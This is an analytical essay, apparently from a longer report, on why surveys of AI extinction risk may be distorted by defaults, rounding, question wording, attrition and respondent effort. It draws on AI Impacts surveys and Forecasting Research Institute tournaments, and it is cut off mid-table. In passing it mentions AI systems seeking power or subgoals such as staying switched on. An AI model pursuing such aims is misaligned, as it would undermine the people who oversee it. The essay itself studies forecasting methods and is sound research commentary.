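The default is the answer a person would give without any thought. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far her thinking moves her away from the default. At λ = 1 she reports what she believes, and at λ = 0 she reports the default whatever the question. In an article for a wider audience, Enke and Graeber illustrate the default with an example from 2011. Intelligence officers gave Barack Obama estimates of the probability that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan, ranging from 30% to 95%, and he replied that it was "50:50".

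Under this model, respondents can greatly overstate small risks. If a respondent believes a risk is 0.1% and gives that belief a weight (λ) of 0.9, with the remaining 0.1 on a default of 50%, she reports 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.1%, which is roughly fifty times her belief.

But she may think in ratios, such as "one in a thousand", rather than percentages. The same pull might then work on the log-odds scale. A belief of 0.1% has log-odds of −6.91, and the default of 50% has log-odds of 0. Her reported answer would have log-odds of 0.9 × −6.91 = −6.22, which is a probability of 0.2%. The table repeats the calculation for other beliefs, with the same λ and default.

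| Belief | Report if the pull works on percentages | Report if the pull works on log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 5.0% | 0.0004% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 14% | 12% |
| 90% | 86% | 88% |

In the percentage column, a belief of one in a million and a belief of one in a thousand produce almost the same answer. A reader who saw 5% from both people would conclude that they agreed. In the log-odds column, the two answers still differ by a factor of about 500. The choice of scale hardly matters for beliefs between 10% and 90%, so studies of ordinary forecasts could miss the problem.

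The experiments don't settle which column is closer to the truth. Enke and Graeber fitted their data both ways and found the pull both times. In the log-odds version they also replaced answers of 0% with 1%, so those fits can't show how people report a risk of 0.1%. Some evidence also suggests that λ is higher for extreme probabilities, since in the tasks with bags and lotteries, people had less doubt when the correct answer was near 0% or 100%. They didn't in the stock market task, and extinction from AI seems more like the stock market in this respect, because nothing on the survey page makes it obvious that the right answer is tiny.

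Medians are also hard to interpret, because the same formula describes people who think with probability λ and otherwise answer at random. Enke and Graeber accept either interpretation. If 1,000 people all believe a risk is 0.1% and each moves a tenth of the way to 50%, the mean and the median are both 5.1%. If instead 900 report 0.1% and the other 100 give random numbers averaging 50%, the mean is still 5.1%, but the median is 0.1%. So a published median could be fifty times too high or exactly right, depending on whether everyone was slightly unsure or a few people weren't trying.

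The default needn't be 50% either. Enke and Graeber also moved it experimentally in the 2019 version of their work. Some researchers think people start from an equal split among the options, which would be 33% each for three scenarios. An AI researcher who has heard colleagues mention 5% or 10% might start there. With a default of 5%, a belief of 0.1% becomes 0.6% on the percentage scale, and a belief of 30% falls to 27.5%. This pull toward the default would make sceptics and worried researchers look more alike than they are.

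These findings concern doubt, which is different from haste. Enke and Graeber found that the total time people took over the study was largely unrelated to their cognitive uncertainty. Hurrying on a single question could still have an effect, but a page timer is a poor way to find the people whose answers need correcting. People who had time to work through a hard problem would probably rely less on a default, but this is an inference from the experiments on difficulty, because Enke and Graeber did not vary how long people had.

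### Rounding a small risk to nothing

Hurried respondents can also round a small risk down to zero. A respondent who believes a risk is 0.1% but thinks in whole percentages must choose between 0% and 1%. If she rounds to the nearest, she answers 0%. If she feels that 0% would mean "impossible", she answers 1%, which is ten times what she believes.

Suppose ten people all believe a risk is 0.1% but round their answers to whole percentages. If nine type 0% and one types 1%, the mean is 0.1%, which matches their belief, but the median is 0%. If six type 1% and four type 0%, the mean is 0.6% and the median is 1%. Unlike the pull toward 50%, rounding can push estimates of small risks up or down, depending on how many people are reluctant to call something impossible. A question that mentions extinction might well increase that reluctance.

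Answer formats with explicit options removed the excess of 50% answers, but they can make very small probabilities harder to report. A scale marked only in whole percentages has no option between 0% and 1%, where the sceptics in Rosenberg's debate project had their median. Someone who wants to report one in a thousand needs a box that accepts decimals, or a different format.

### The same risk as a percentage and as odds

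Alongside its 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 members of the public with college degrees, recruited through Prolific, about some of the same risks. They gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and its experts (6% and 3%).

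The institute then surveyed the same group again in a new format, which began with about ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, with examples | First divided by second |
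|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With a world population of 8 billion, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. A government would set a very different budget for AI safety depending on which of these probabilities it used.

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is the fullest discussion of this result by someone who worked on it. Karger, the institute's research director, explains that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. He mentions an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that as an optimist she leaned toward a low risk of extinction from AI, and answered "Maybe like 15%"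 when asked whether that meant zero.

The default-pull model can reproduce the drop. If people really believed the risk was 1 in 30 million, a pull of only 4% toward 50% would make them report 2%, because 0.04 × 50% is 2%. On the log-odds scale, the pull would have to be 77%. So the result makes sense if people answering in percentages are nearly sure that the risk is negligible and add a little for doubt.

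However, 1 in 30 million is not a reliable measure of what the respondents believed. The second survey used a different format and different examples, and the respondents had seen the question before, so nobody can say how much each of these mattered. The examples clearly had some effect, because when the institute later removed the least likely ones, several respondents chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger suggests that respondents may be badly miscalibrated, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, their answers only rank the risk as less likely than anything on the list, and the number means very little.

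The experiment does show that most of these people had no settled probability in mind. Someone who had worked out a 2% risk would have converted it to 1 in 50 and ignored the reference to lightning. Comparing the two formats therefore tests coherence, and the typical answers differed by a factor of more than half a million. But no one timed the respondents or varied their effort, so the experiment can't show whether another hour of thought would have produced a stable answer. In the same interview, Karger says researchers don't yet know whether people estimate low probabilities better off the cuff or after thinking hard.

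The result also doesn't carry over directly to experts. By September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute hadn't repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. Many of them had a view on AI risk before the tournament began, which should make their estimates harder to shift. They were also far more accurate than the public on questions whose answers are now known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the 3rd percentile.

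Still, the effect on the public was so large that the format could seriously distort experts' estimates even if they were much more resistant to it. If the effect on experts were a thousand times smaller, their estimates would still fall 600-fold, and their 3% for extinction from AI would become 0.005%. Wording does affect experts' answers to other questions. For example, AI researchers give much later dates for the automation of all occupations than of all tasks. It would be worth repeating the odds experiment with experts before anyone relies on the difference between 3% and 0.3%.

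Researchers can look for the better format by testing it on risks with known answers. Karger describes a study led by Pavel Atanasov in which people estimate the chance of dying from causes such as lightning, to see which ways of asking produce the most accurate estimates. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that the format affects accuracy. But a format that works for lightning may not work for extinction, for which there are no death statistics to recall.

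### A question that careful people could misread

Some wrong answers have little to do with the respondent. In the first wave of Murphy's panel, in 2025, experts considered three scenarios for AI in 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. They estimated what percentage of the panel's members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The original report wrongly stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

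titotal, a blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained the mistake in December 2025, after another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, had spotted it. A person might be estimating the chance of rapid progress, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, or the share of the panel that will choose it. The question was about the share, a footnote in the report described the most common choice, and the main text gave the result as the chance of rapid progress.

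Whether rapid progress will happen and whether the panel will mostly choose "rapid" have different answers, even for someone who reasons perfectly. For example, a forecaster might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and think the panel has a 90% chance of mostly choosing "rapid" if it happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Her probability that the panel will mostly choose "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%.

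Suppose she expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't, which is close to titotal's own example. The share she expects on average is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or 35%. The organisers scored forecasts by squared error, so 35% is her best answer. If they had used absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares.

| How she reads the question | Her best answer |
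|---|---|
| The chance of rapid progress | 23% |
| The chance that "rapid" is the most common choice | 36% |
| The share choosing "rapid", scored by squared error | 35% |
| The share choosing "rapid", scored by absolute error | 20% |

The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose the experts' average answer was 23%. If they had all understood the question and shared her expectations about the panel, their average belief in rapid progress, p, would satisfy 20% + 65% × p = 23%, so p would be about 4.6%. If they had all misread the question as asking for the chance of rapid progress, their average belief would be 23%. The published average is consistent with either case, or any mixture of the two.

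titotal thinks that many people misread it. The question took up three and a half pages, most of them describing the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what respondents had to estimate. One superforecaster on the panel admitted to having misread it. And since the report's own writers had confused the three versions, it would be surprising if their respondents hadn't.

Bouchard also argued that the scenarios could pull everyone's answers toward faster progress, because even the slow one was ambitious enough to include household robots that could load a dishwasher. The team replied that other people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. When readers disagree that much about what a scenario describes, two people could give the same answer and expect very different futures.

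The institute accepted titotal's main criticism and corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. But it defended asking about the panel's votes, because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. That would make a direct forecast impossible to score, while anyone can count votes. Karger added that even if a respondent will call progress rapid whatever happens, their forecast of what their peers will say may still be informative. The team also pointed out that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that the error didn't overturn them.

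The case for scoring is good, but the 23% still doesn't measure what experts believe about AI. As titotal points out, two people might both predict that half the panel will say "rapid", one because they give rapid progress a 50% chance and trust the panel to recognise it, and the other because they think the panel will answer at random. Even if both answer carefully, a single number can't distinguish their views.

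More effort would have helped only the respondents who skimmed the page and missed the words about the panel. A careful forecaster who noticed them would still have needed the scoring rule to choose between 35% and 20%, and a reader of the report would still have needed to know that forecaster's opinion of the panel to infer her belief about AI. Extra care might also have increased the spread of the answers, because some people would have worked out the share while others kept the obvious reading. An analyst who then gave more weight to slower respondents would unknowingly have changed how much each interpretation of the question counted toward the average.

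titotal's proposed solution is to ask for the chance of each scenario directly, and then to add one or two questions about the panel that the organisers can score. This would separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel. It would also make the survey longer, and a longer survey gives people more reason to satisfice.

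## Large surveys of AI researchers

The 5% median for human extinction or similar disempowerment comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In an FAQ from October 2025, AI Impacts still described the 2024 results as "coming soon". Researchers were still using the 2023 figures in spring 2026, for example in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

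*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. That is an opinion about policy, not a probability, so it can't be used to update the 5% estimate.

### How the 2023 survey worked

Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Of the people at those working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. The 2022 wave covered only two of the venues and had 738 respondents.

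The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that worried researchers would have no special reason to accept. In a pilot, the team offered $50 to one group of about 1,000 people and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 for 15 minutes of work, or $200 an hour. Payment can make a sample more representative by bringing in researchers with little interest in the topic, but some of them may have little reason to think hard about their answers.

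The promise of 15 minutes and the request for "current best guesses" come from the 2022 form, which has seven numbered parts, leaving about two minutes for each. The 2023 wave was probably about as long. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all the questions as identical to those in earlier waves, and the FAQ, which mainly covers 2023, refers to "a quarter of an hour".

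Random assignment kept the survey short. The team wanted forecasts for 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, with three numbers for each. Each respondent saw only four tasks and so entered 12 numbers instead of 117. The team also split respondents at random among three versions of the extinction question, which came near the end, after a typical respondent had already entered about twenty numbers.

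### Traces of effort

AI Impacts had at least some information about speed, because the introduction to the 2022 form told respondents that the survey software would automatically report "survey timing" to the organisers. But the main text of Grace's 2023 paper gives no completion times, either for the whole survey or for single questions, and its data-cleaning steps don't include removing people who answered too fast. The 5% median therefore has no published timing figure like the 44 minutes for experts on Murphy's panel.

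*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, links to the full anonymised responses. If they include how long each respondent took, an analyst could, in an afternoon, compare the extinction estimates of the fastest quarter of respondents with those of the slowest, though total time is only a crude guide to the effort behind any one answer.

The paper's best sign of careless or confused answering is a coherence check. Respondents gave either the chance that AI would reach a milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years, or the number of years until that chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. In both cases, the chance can't be lower over a longer period, but 196 people, or 7% of the sample, gave at least one set of answers in which it was.

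Some respondents whose probabilities fell for later dates had probably misread the question. Someone who enters 50%, 30% and 20% may be dividing 100% among three periods, when the question asks for the total chance by each date. If the same person enters 20%, 30% and 50% on the next question, the answer looks coherent but probably contains the same mistake. The team removed answers with falling probabilities. It also checked these respondents' other answers to questions with fixed dates, and removed those that added up to exactly 100%. It removed individual answers rather than respondents, so someone who misread a question about laundry could still count fully in the extinction median. That's reasonable if the mistake was about dates, but less so if it came from rushing.

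Respondents didn't have to explain their answers. The 2022 form has optional boxes asking which considerations had been important, and in 2023 only a random subset received extra open questions. Before the survey went out, the team had test respondents talk aloud as they worked through it. This can reveal confusing questions, but not how much thought the 2,778 respondents gave their answers.

### Non-response is a separate problem

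Critics of the survey often cite its 15% response rate, which is a separate problem from low effort. A low response rate can mean that careful researchers who ignored the email are missing from the sample, but it doesn't show how much effort the respondents made. A researcher who rushes through the survey in six minutes still raises both the response rate and the completion rate.

AI Impacts has good evidence that few people abandoned the survey after they began answering. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the last page, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. In its FAQ, AI Impacts also considers a worst case, in which the 5% who dropped out and another 5% who skipped the later extinction question were the least worried people in the sample. The true medians would then be at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers,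 which are both still 5%.

It's harder to rule out bias from people who never started the survey. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Women took part at about two thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also took part less often, but gave higher extinction estimates. AI Impacts expects the overall effect on the results to be small, partly because the invitation was vague.

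Gathering respondents in a less neutral way can greatly change the results. Before the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk* began, the audience answered an adapted version of the extinction question. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers. Factors other than effort could have contributed to this gap. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, and they answered more than two years later, in ranges rather than exact numbers.

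### Four questions about extinction

Nearly every respondent in 2023 answered two questions about very bad outcomes. For one, they assumed that high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point, and divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other was one of the three versions of the extinction question.

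| Event | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence has an extremely bad impact | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| AI advances do so within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI does so | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

AI Impacts treats the similar medians as evidence that the result is robust. The similarity does show that the 5% doesn't depend on the wording of one question. But shallow answering would also produce similar medians, because respondents who report a default, such as 5% because it sounds low without sounding complacent, can give the same answer to any of these questions.

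Careful respondents could also give similar answers, for instance if they expect nearly all the danger to come within a century. But they shouldn't give a higher probability to loss of control than to AI advances in general, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet the median was twice as high for loss of control, as it had been in 2022. Each person saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the versions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine.

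The doubling is less dramatic than it looks. On the question about control, about 340 people (51.4% of respondents) answered 10% or more. If ten of them had given a lower number, the median would have been below 10%. When answers bunch at round numbers, a median can double after a small change in opinion or stay the same after a large one. If 49 people say 1%, two say 5% and 49 say 50%, the median is 5%, even though almost nobody gave that answer.

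The means show a bigger inconsistency. If respondents count extinction and permanent disempowerment as extremely bad, disasters that involve high-level machine intelligence can account for at most 9.0 percentage points of the mean risk from AI advances. The other 7.2 points would have to come from AI that never reaches that level, and I doubt many respondents had this in mind.

The format may explain part of the gap. Respondents who split 100% among five outcomes can raise one probability only by lowering another. A single blank box has no such constraint, and people with no idea may simply write 50. Some may also think disempowerment needn't be extremely bad. Since the same people answered both questions, an analyst could count from the individual responses how many gave the narrower event the higher probability.

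### All tasks or all jobs

Answers to the timing questions shifted far more. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, compared with 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 survey. The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 is hard to justify, because occupations consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

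The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Each date is the year in which that average reached 50%, not a median. People who think a milestone will never happen can delay the date a great deal. If a fifth of respondents answer "never", the rest must reach an average of 62.5% before the whole group reaches 50%. A few thoughtless answers of "never" would therefore shift the date more than a few thoughtless answers of 30 years.

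Respondents also had to do more work to answer the jobs question. Before giving a date for all occupations, they forecast when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job likely to be among the last replaced. Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking through examples may have shifted the answers. If so, a few minutes of thinking about specific jobs can push a forecast back by decades, and respondents put less thought into the 2047 date.

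Other explanations are possible. Only the tasks version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would replace workers, although the question asked when machines would be able to do the work. To separate these causes, the team could show the list of occupations to half of the tasks group. If that half gave later dates than the other half, the extra thinking would be the likely reason.

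Another comparison is easier to interpret because it concerns a single event, the arrival of high-level machine intelligence. Respondents who had to name the year for a given probability put a 50% chance of it 17 years away, while those who had to name the probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the team gave them equal weight. A respondent with a settled forecast would give the same one in either format, so many of these researchers must have been working out their views as they answered.

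### Dietterich's criticism and the reply

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he doubts that most respondents are "performing a careful risk analysis" and argues for funding research that assesses each risk and benefit. He also objects to questions that require people to assume high-level machine intelligence will be built.

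Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted answering the survey, though a response like his still counts as complete. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in the same article that it is important to know whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern. The later FAQ responds, without naming Dietterich, to a similar complaint, that experts have no valid technical basis for such predictions. It argues that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and that even uncertain guesses are enough to refute this. I think that is right, because a researcher who types 5% after ten seconds has at least shown that she isn't confident the risk is zero.

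This doesn't mean the risk is near 5%, and AI Impacts doesn't claim that it is. The organisers and Dietterich disagree less than their argument suggests, since both want more dedicated analysis. Dietterich's claim about most respondents is plausible but still a guess, because he offers no data on how they worked and the organisers haven't published the completion times that might test it.

AI Impacts' most useful evidence is that the median for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The FAQ uses this to show that people with a special interest in AI risk didn't produce the headline figure, and it is good evidence for that.

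This result is harder to interpret as evidence about effort. These respondents had at most discussed the subject a few times, so their 5% mostly reflected a few minutes' thought, which fits Dietterich's suspicion. But people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about it gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, and one would expect lower numbers if thinking made the risk look negligible. However, people who already find AI alarming are more likely to spend time thinking about it, so their estimates can't show how the same amount of thought would change everyone else's.

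The FAQ also considers whether people who say 5% might believe the risk is tiny. It argues that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. This answers the worry about rounding well, but it doesn't address the pull toward 50%, which can inflate a tiny estimate much further. The estimates from people who had thought a lot about the subject are a better defence, because the pull could explain them only if it were about as strong in people with developed views as in people with none.

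### Smaller surveys

People who work on AI safety have usually thought about the question before they are surveyed. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and how likely the same outcome was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, respectively. These outcomes include more than extinction, so the medians aren't directly comparable to the 5%.

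In comments on Bensinger's survey, many respondents called their numbers uncertain or unstable, or said they might answer differently if they spent more time. Several said their answers depended on how they read the question. One gave 50% but thought 15% might be closer under a narrower reading. So even after years of prior thought, these specialists didn't have settled probabilities for the events as worded.

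The comments would make a poor measure of effort, though. People who gave high probabilities tended to write more about the substance of the questions, and Bensinger didn't know why. Giving more weight to people who wrote longer comments would have raised the estimate of risk, whether or not they had thought harder.

A February 2026 survey connected with the Summit on Existential Security went to leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, about half put their median date for artificial general intelligence between 2032 and 2037. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the corresponding range for automating all tasks or jobs ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The 2023 range is much wider, though the surveys used different definitions and took place at different times.

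The safety leaders had very likely thought about the subject before, since that was more or less why they were on the list. Their agreement is weaker evidence of individual effort, because people who read the same forecasts and meet at the same conferences can arrive at similar dates without each working out the answer. Being on the list also doesn't show how long anyone spent on the form.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to measure something closer to engagement with arguments. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. According to the form, the questions would take less than ten minutes and the reading less than five. Field asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, but he didn't ask for a probability of catastrophe.

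Many respondents knew little about the arguments. 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of those who knew a fair amount about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

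Familiarity with a term is a better sign of prior thought than a claim to have thought "a lot", but it doesn't test understanding. The correlations also don't show that learning the arguments makes people worry. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in which Field took part. They knew the terms and rejected the idea of an easy off switch, and even a small group like this can account for much of a correlation.

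Field also ran a small experiment. He randomly assigned each person one of four short texts and asked for their views on the nine statements before and after reading it. Three of the texts were warnings about advanced technology, and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but the data weren't strong enough to show that the reading had an effect. Only 87 of the 111 people reached the last part of the survey, after the text, and less than five minutes of reading is a weak test of how much engaging with arguments can change people's views.

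## Whether long debate changes AI risk estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice given people far more time than Field did to engage with arguments about risk. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people argued about threats to humanity for four months. The institute ran a debate project in April and May 2023, and all eleven sceptics in it had taken part in the tournament. Both times, the two sides disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start.

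### The 2022 tournament

The recruiting notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people to forecast threats from AI, biology, climate change and nuclear war, and to write explanations that would persuade others. The institute chose 80 experts, 32 of them in AI, and 89 superforecasters.

The experts had generally given existential risk more thought beforehand than the superforecasters had. Among the experts, 44% said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

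The tournament had four stages. Participants made their own forecasts and refined them in teams before superforecasters and experts debated one another. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, counted 59 questions. He recalls that the organisers asked each person to focus on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. The institute counts 172, probably because it treats each date or part of a question separately. By either count, extinction from AI was one topic among dozens.

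The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts, good rationales and persuading others. Because they can't score forecasts about 2100 for decades, for long-run questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will answer. A forecaster who believes a risk is 5% but expects the others' median to be 1% does best by predicting 1% for them. This gives forecasters a reason to learn what the other side thinks, but not to agree with it.

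At the end of the debate, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, which includes lesser disasters, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side materially changed the other's views. The debate therefore can't have done much to narrow the eightfold gap on extinction.

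The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. This is the tournament's most direct evidence about effort. If the two sides still disagreed because people participated too little, the most active participants should have changed their views more than the rest. However, people may post a lot because they are sure of their views and want to convert others, and they would be slow to change their minds however long the debate lasted.

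The announcement also reports that participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Among the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this, the median for extinction from AI was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. This finding might seem to be about engagement.

Perhaps listening to everyone made these people less worried, but people also tend to assume that others think as they do. If the group's true median is 0.4%, someone who believes 0.3% and assumes that everyone agrees will predict the median well without reading any comments, while someone who believes 20% and makes the same assumption will predict it badly.

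### Participants' accounts of the effort

Several participants later described the tournament in online comments. These accounts are from memory and come only from people who chose to comment, each of whom saw only part of the tournament.

One said that only about a third of the group had joined the discussion, and that a member ruled out existential risk unless God decided to end the world. Another had seen forecasters give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right, and remembered one who predicted that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. Someone else had seen equally baffling answers and concluded that the organisers hadn't been very strict about whom they accepted as superforecasters.

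Coherence checks can catch answers this bad, and a few such answers would hardly shift a median. It would be more damaging if many capable people had gradually stopped trying, and some accounts suggest that they did. Damien Laird, in a post-mortem that Rosenberg and colleagues quote, wrote that teams posted fewer comments and chat messages as the tournament went on. Another participant recalled that by the time experts and superforecasters debated each other, people had been taking part for months and the organisers had dropped the first team stage's requirement to be active on the forum. If these accounts are right, effort was declining during the stage meant to bring the two sides together.

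Others remember it differently. One participant had most of their best discussions in the later stages. McCluskey found the first round of persuasion moderately productive, but thought the debate became far less productive after a couple of weeks, and the persuasion stages went on for nearly three months. He would rather have ignored most of the questions and concentrated on a few sources of disagreement, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. His main success was with someone who couldn't see how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causal reasoning, and the person began to think the problem might be solvable.

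Participants exchanged millions of words across 59 questions. Three million words, for instance, would average nearly 18,000 per person, or about 300 per person on each question. In 300 words, a person can state a view on AI extinction but can't do much to answer objections to it.

Participants also had earlier estimates they could copy. The background material on AI risk listed seven forecasts and surveys, four of which gave 5%. The others gave 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. One participant, whose own estimate was 22%, suspected that many people had treated the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% as the highest estimate they could respectably give. More debate wouldn't necessarily weaken that effect, because everyone had seen the same list.

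Another participant recalled that about an eighth of the group had imitated a forecast by Joe Carlsmith, who argues that AI systems might seek power and so destroy humanity's future. Carlsmith breaks the risk into a chain of steps and multiplies their probabilities. The participant suspected that this method tends to produce answers around 5%, because people who can't picture a step clearly give it a probability too close to 50%.

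For example, a forecaster who gives each of six steps a 60% probability arrives at 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. At 50% per step the result is 1.6%, and at 70% it is 12%. If she would have given each step 30% after careful thought, the result should have been 0.07%. Working through the steps takes more effort than typing 5%, but the pull toward the middle that Enke and Graeber found may affect her answer to every one.

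### Who stayed to the end

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum says that 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. If those rates apply to everyone who took part, about 17 superforecasters and 41 experts left, and about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts stayed.

Attrition alone can shift a median, so it matters whether the final medians include the last forecasts of people who left. If they don't, the number of missing people limits how large the shift could be. If all 17 missing superforecasters had given lower answers than everyone who stayed, the median of the full 89 would be the 28th lowest of the 72 remaining answers. If all 17 had given higher answers, it would be the 45th lowest. The full group's median must therefore lie between about the 39th and 63rd percentiles of the remaining answers.

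The experts' median has no such limits. If all 41 who left had been less worried than the 39 who stayed, the median of the full group would be lower than the answer of every expert who stayed. That is very unlikely, since people presumably quit for many reasons unrelated to their views. Still, the figure for AI comes from a small group, about 16 people if the 32 AI experts left at the same rate as the other experts.

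Comparing the first forecasts of the experts who left with those of the experts who stayed would show whether attrition affected the results. If the forecasts were similar, attrition probably had little effect. If the experts who left had been less worried, their departure would have raised the median, so the median could have stayed level even if the remaining experts lowered their forecasts.

The commenter who gave the dropout rates also suggested that joining was a stranger decision for an expert than for a superforecaster, who was already used to spending a lot of time on forecasting tournaments. The experts who joined might therefore be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more receptive to arguments that AI could cause extinction. The organisers could test this by giving participants a personality questionnaire.

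### The 2023 follow-up

After the tournament, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that many participants hadn't really encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, wasn't enough for even smart people to absorb them. Rosenberg and colleagues designed the debate project partly to test such criticisms. They limited it to AI, asked people to work 3 to 10 hours a week, and paid them by the hour.

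The team chose sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had stood out for good rationales and a collaborative manner. For the concerned group, it looked for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, all of whom it expected to put the risk above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

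As extra preparation, the team asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended three one-hour sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the team moderated about 35 of these calls. Participants and organisers also proposed about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. Most were about events before 2030.

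The sceptics' median of 80 hours was the most the team would pay for, at ten hours a week for eight weeks. This cap probably affected the figure, although some people worked extra hours without pay and individual totals ran from 25 to 100 hours. The concerned group's median of 31 hours was near the bottom of the 24 to 80 hours the team had requested.

Participants estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100.

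| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
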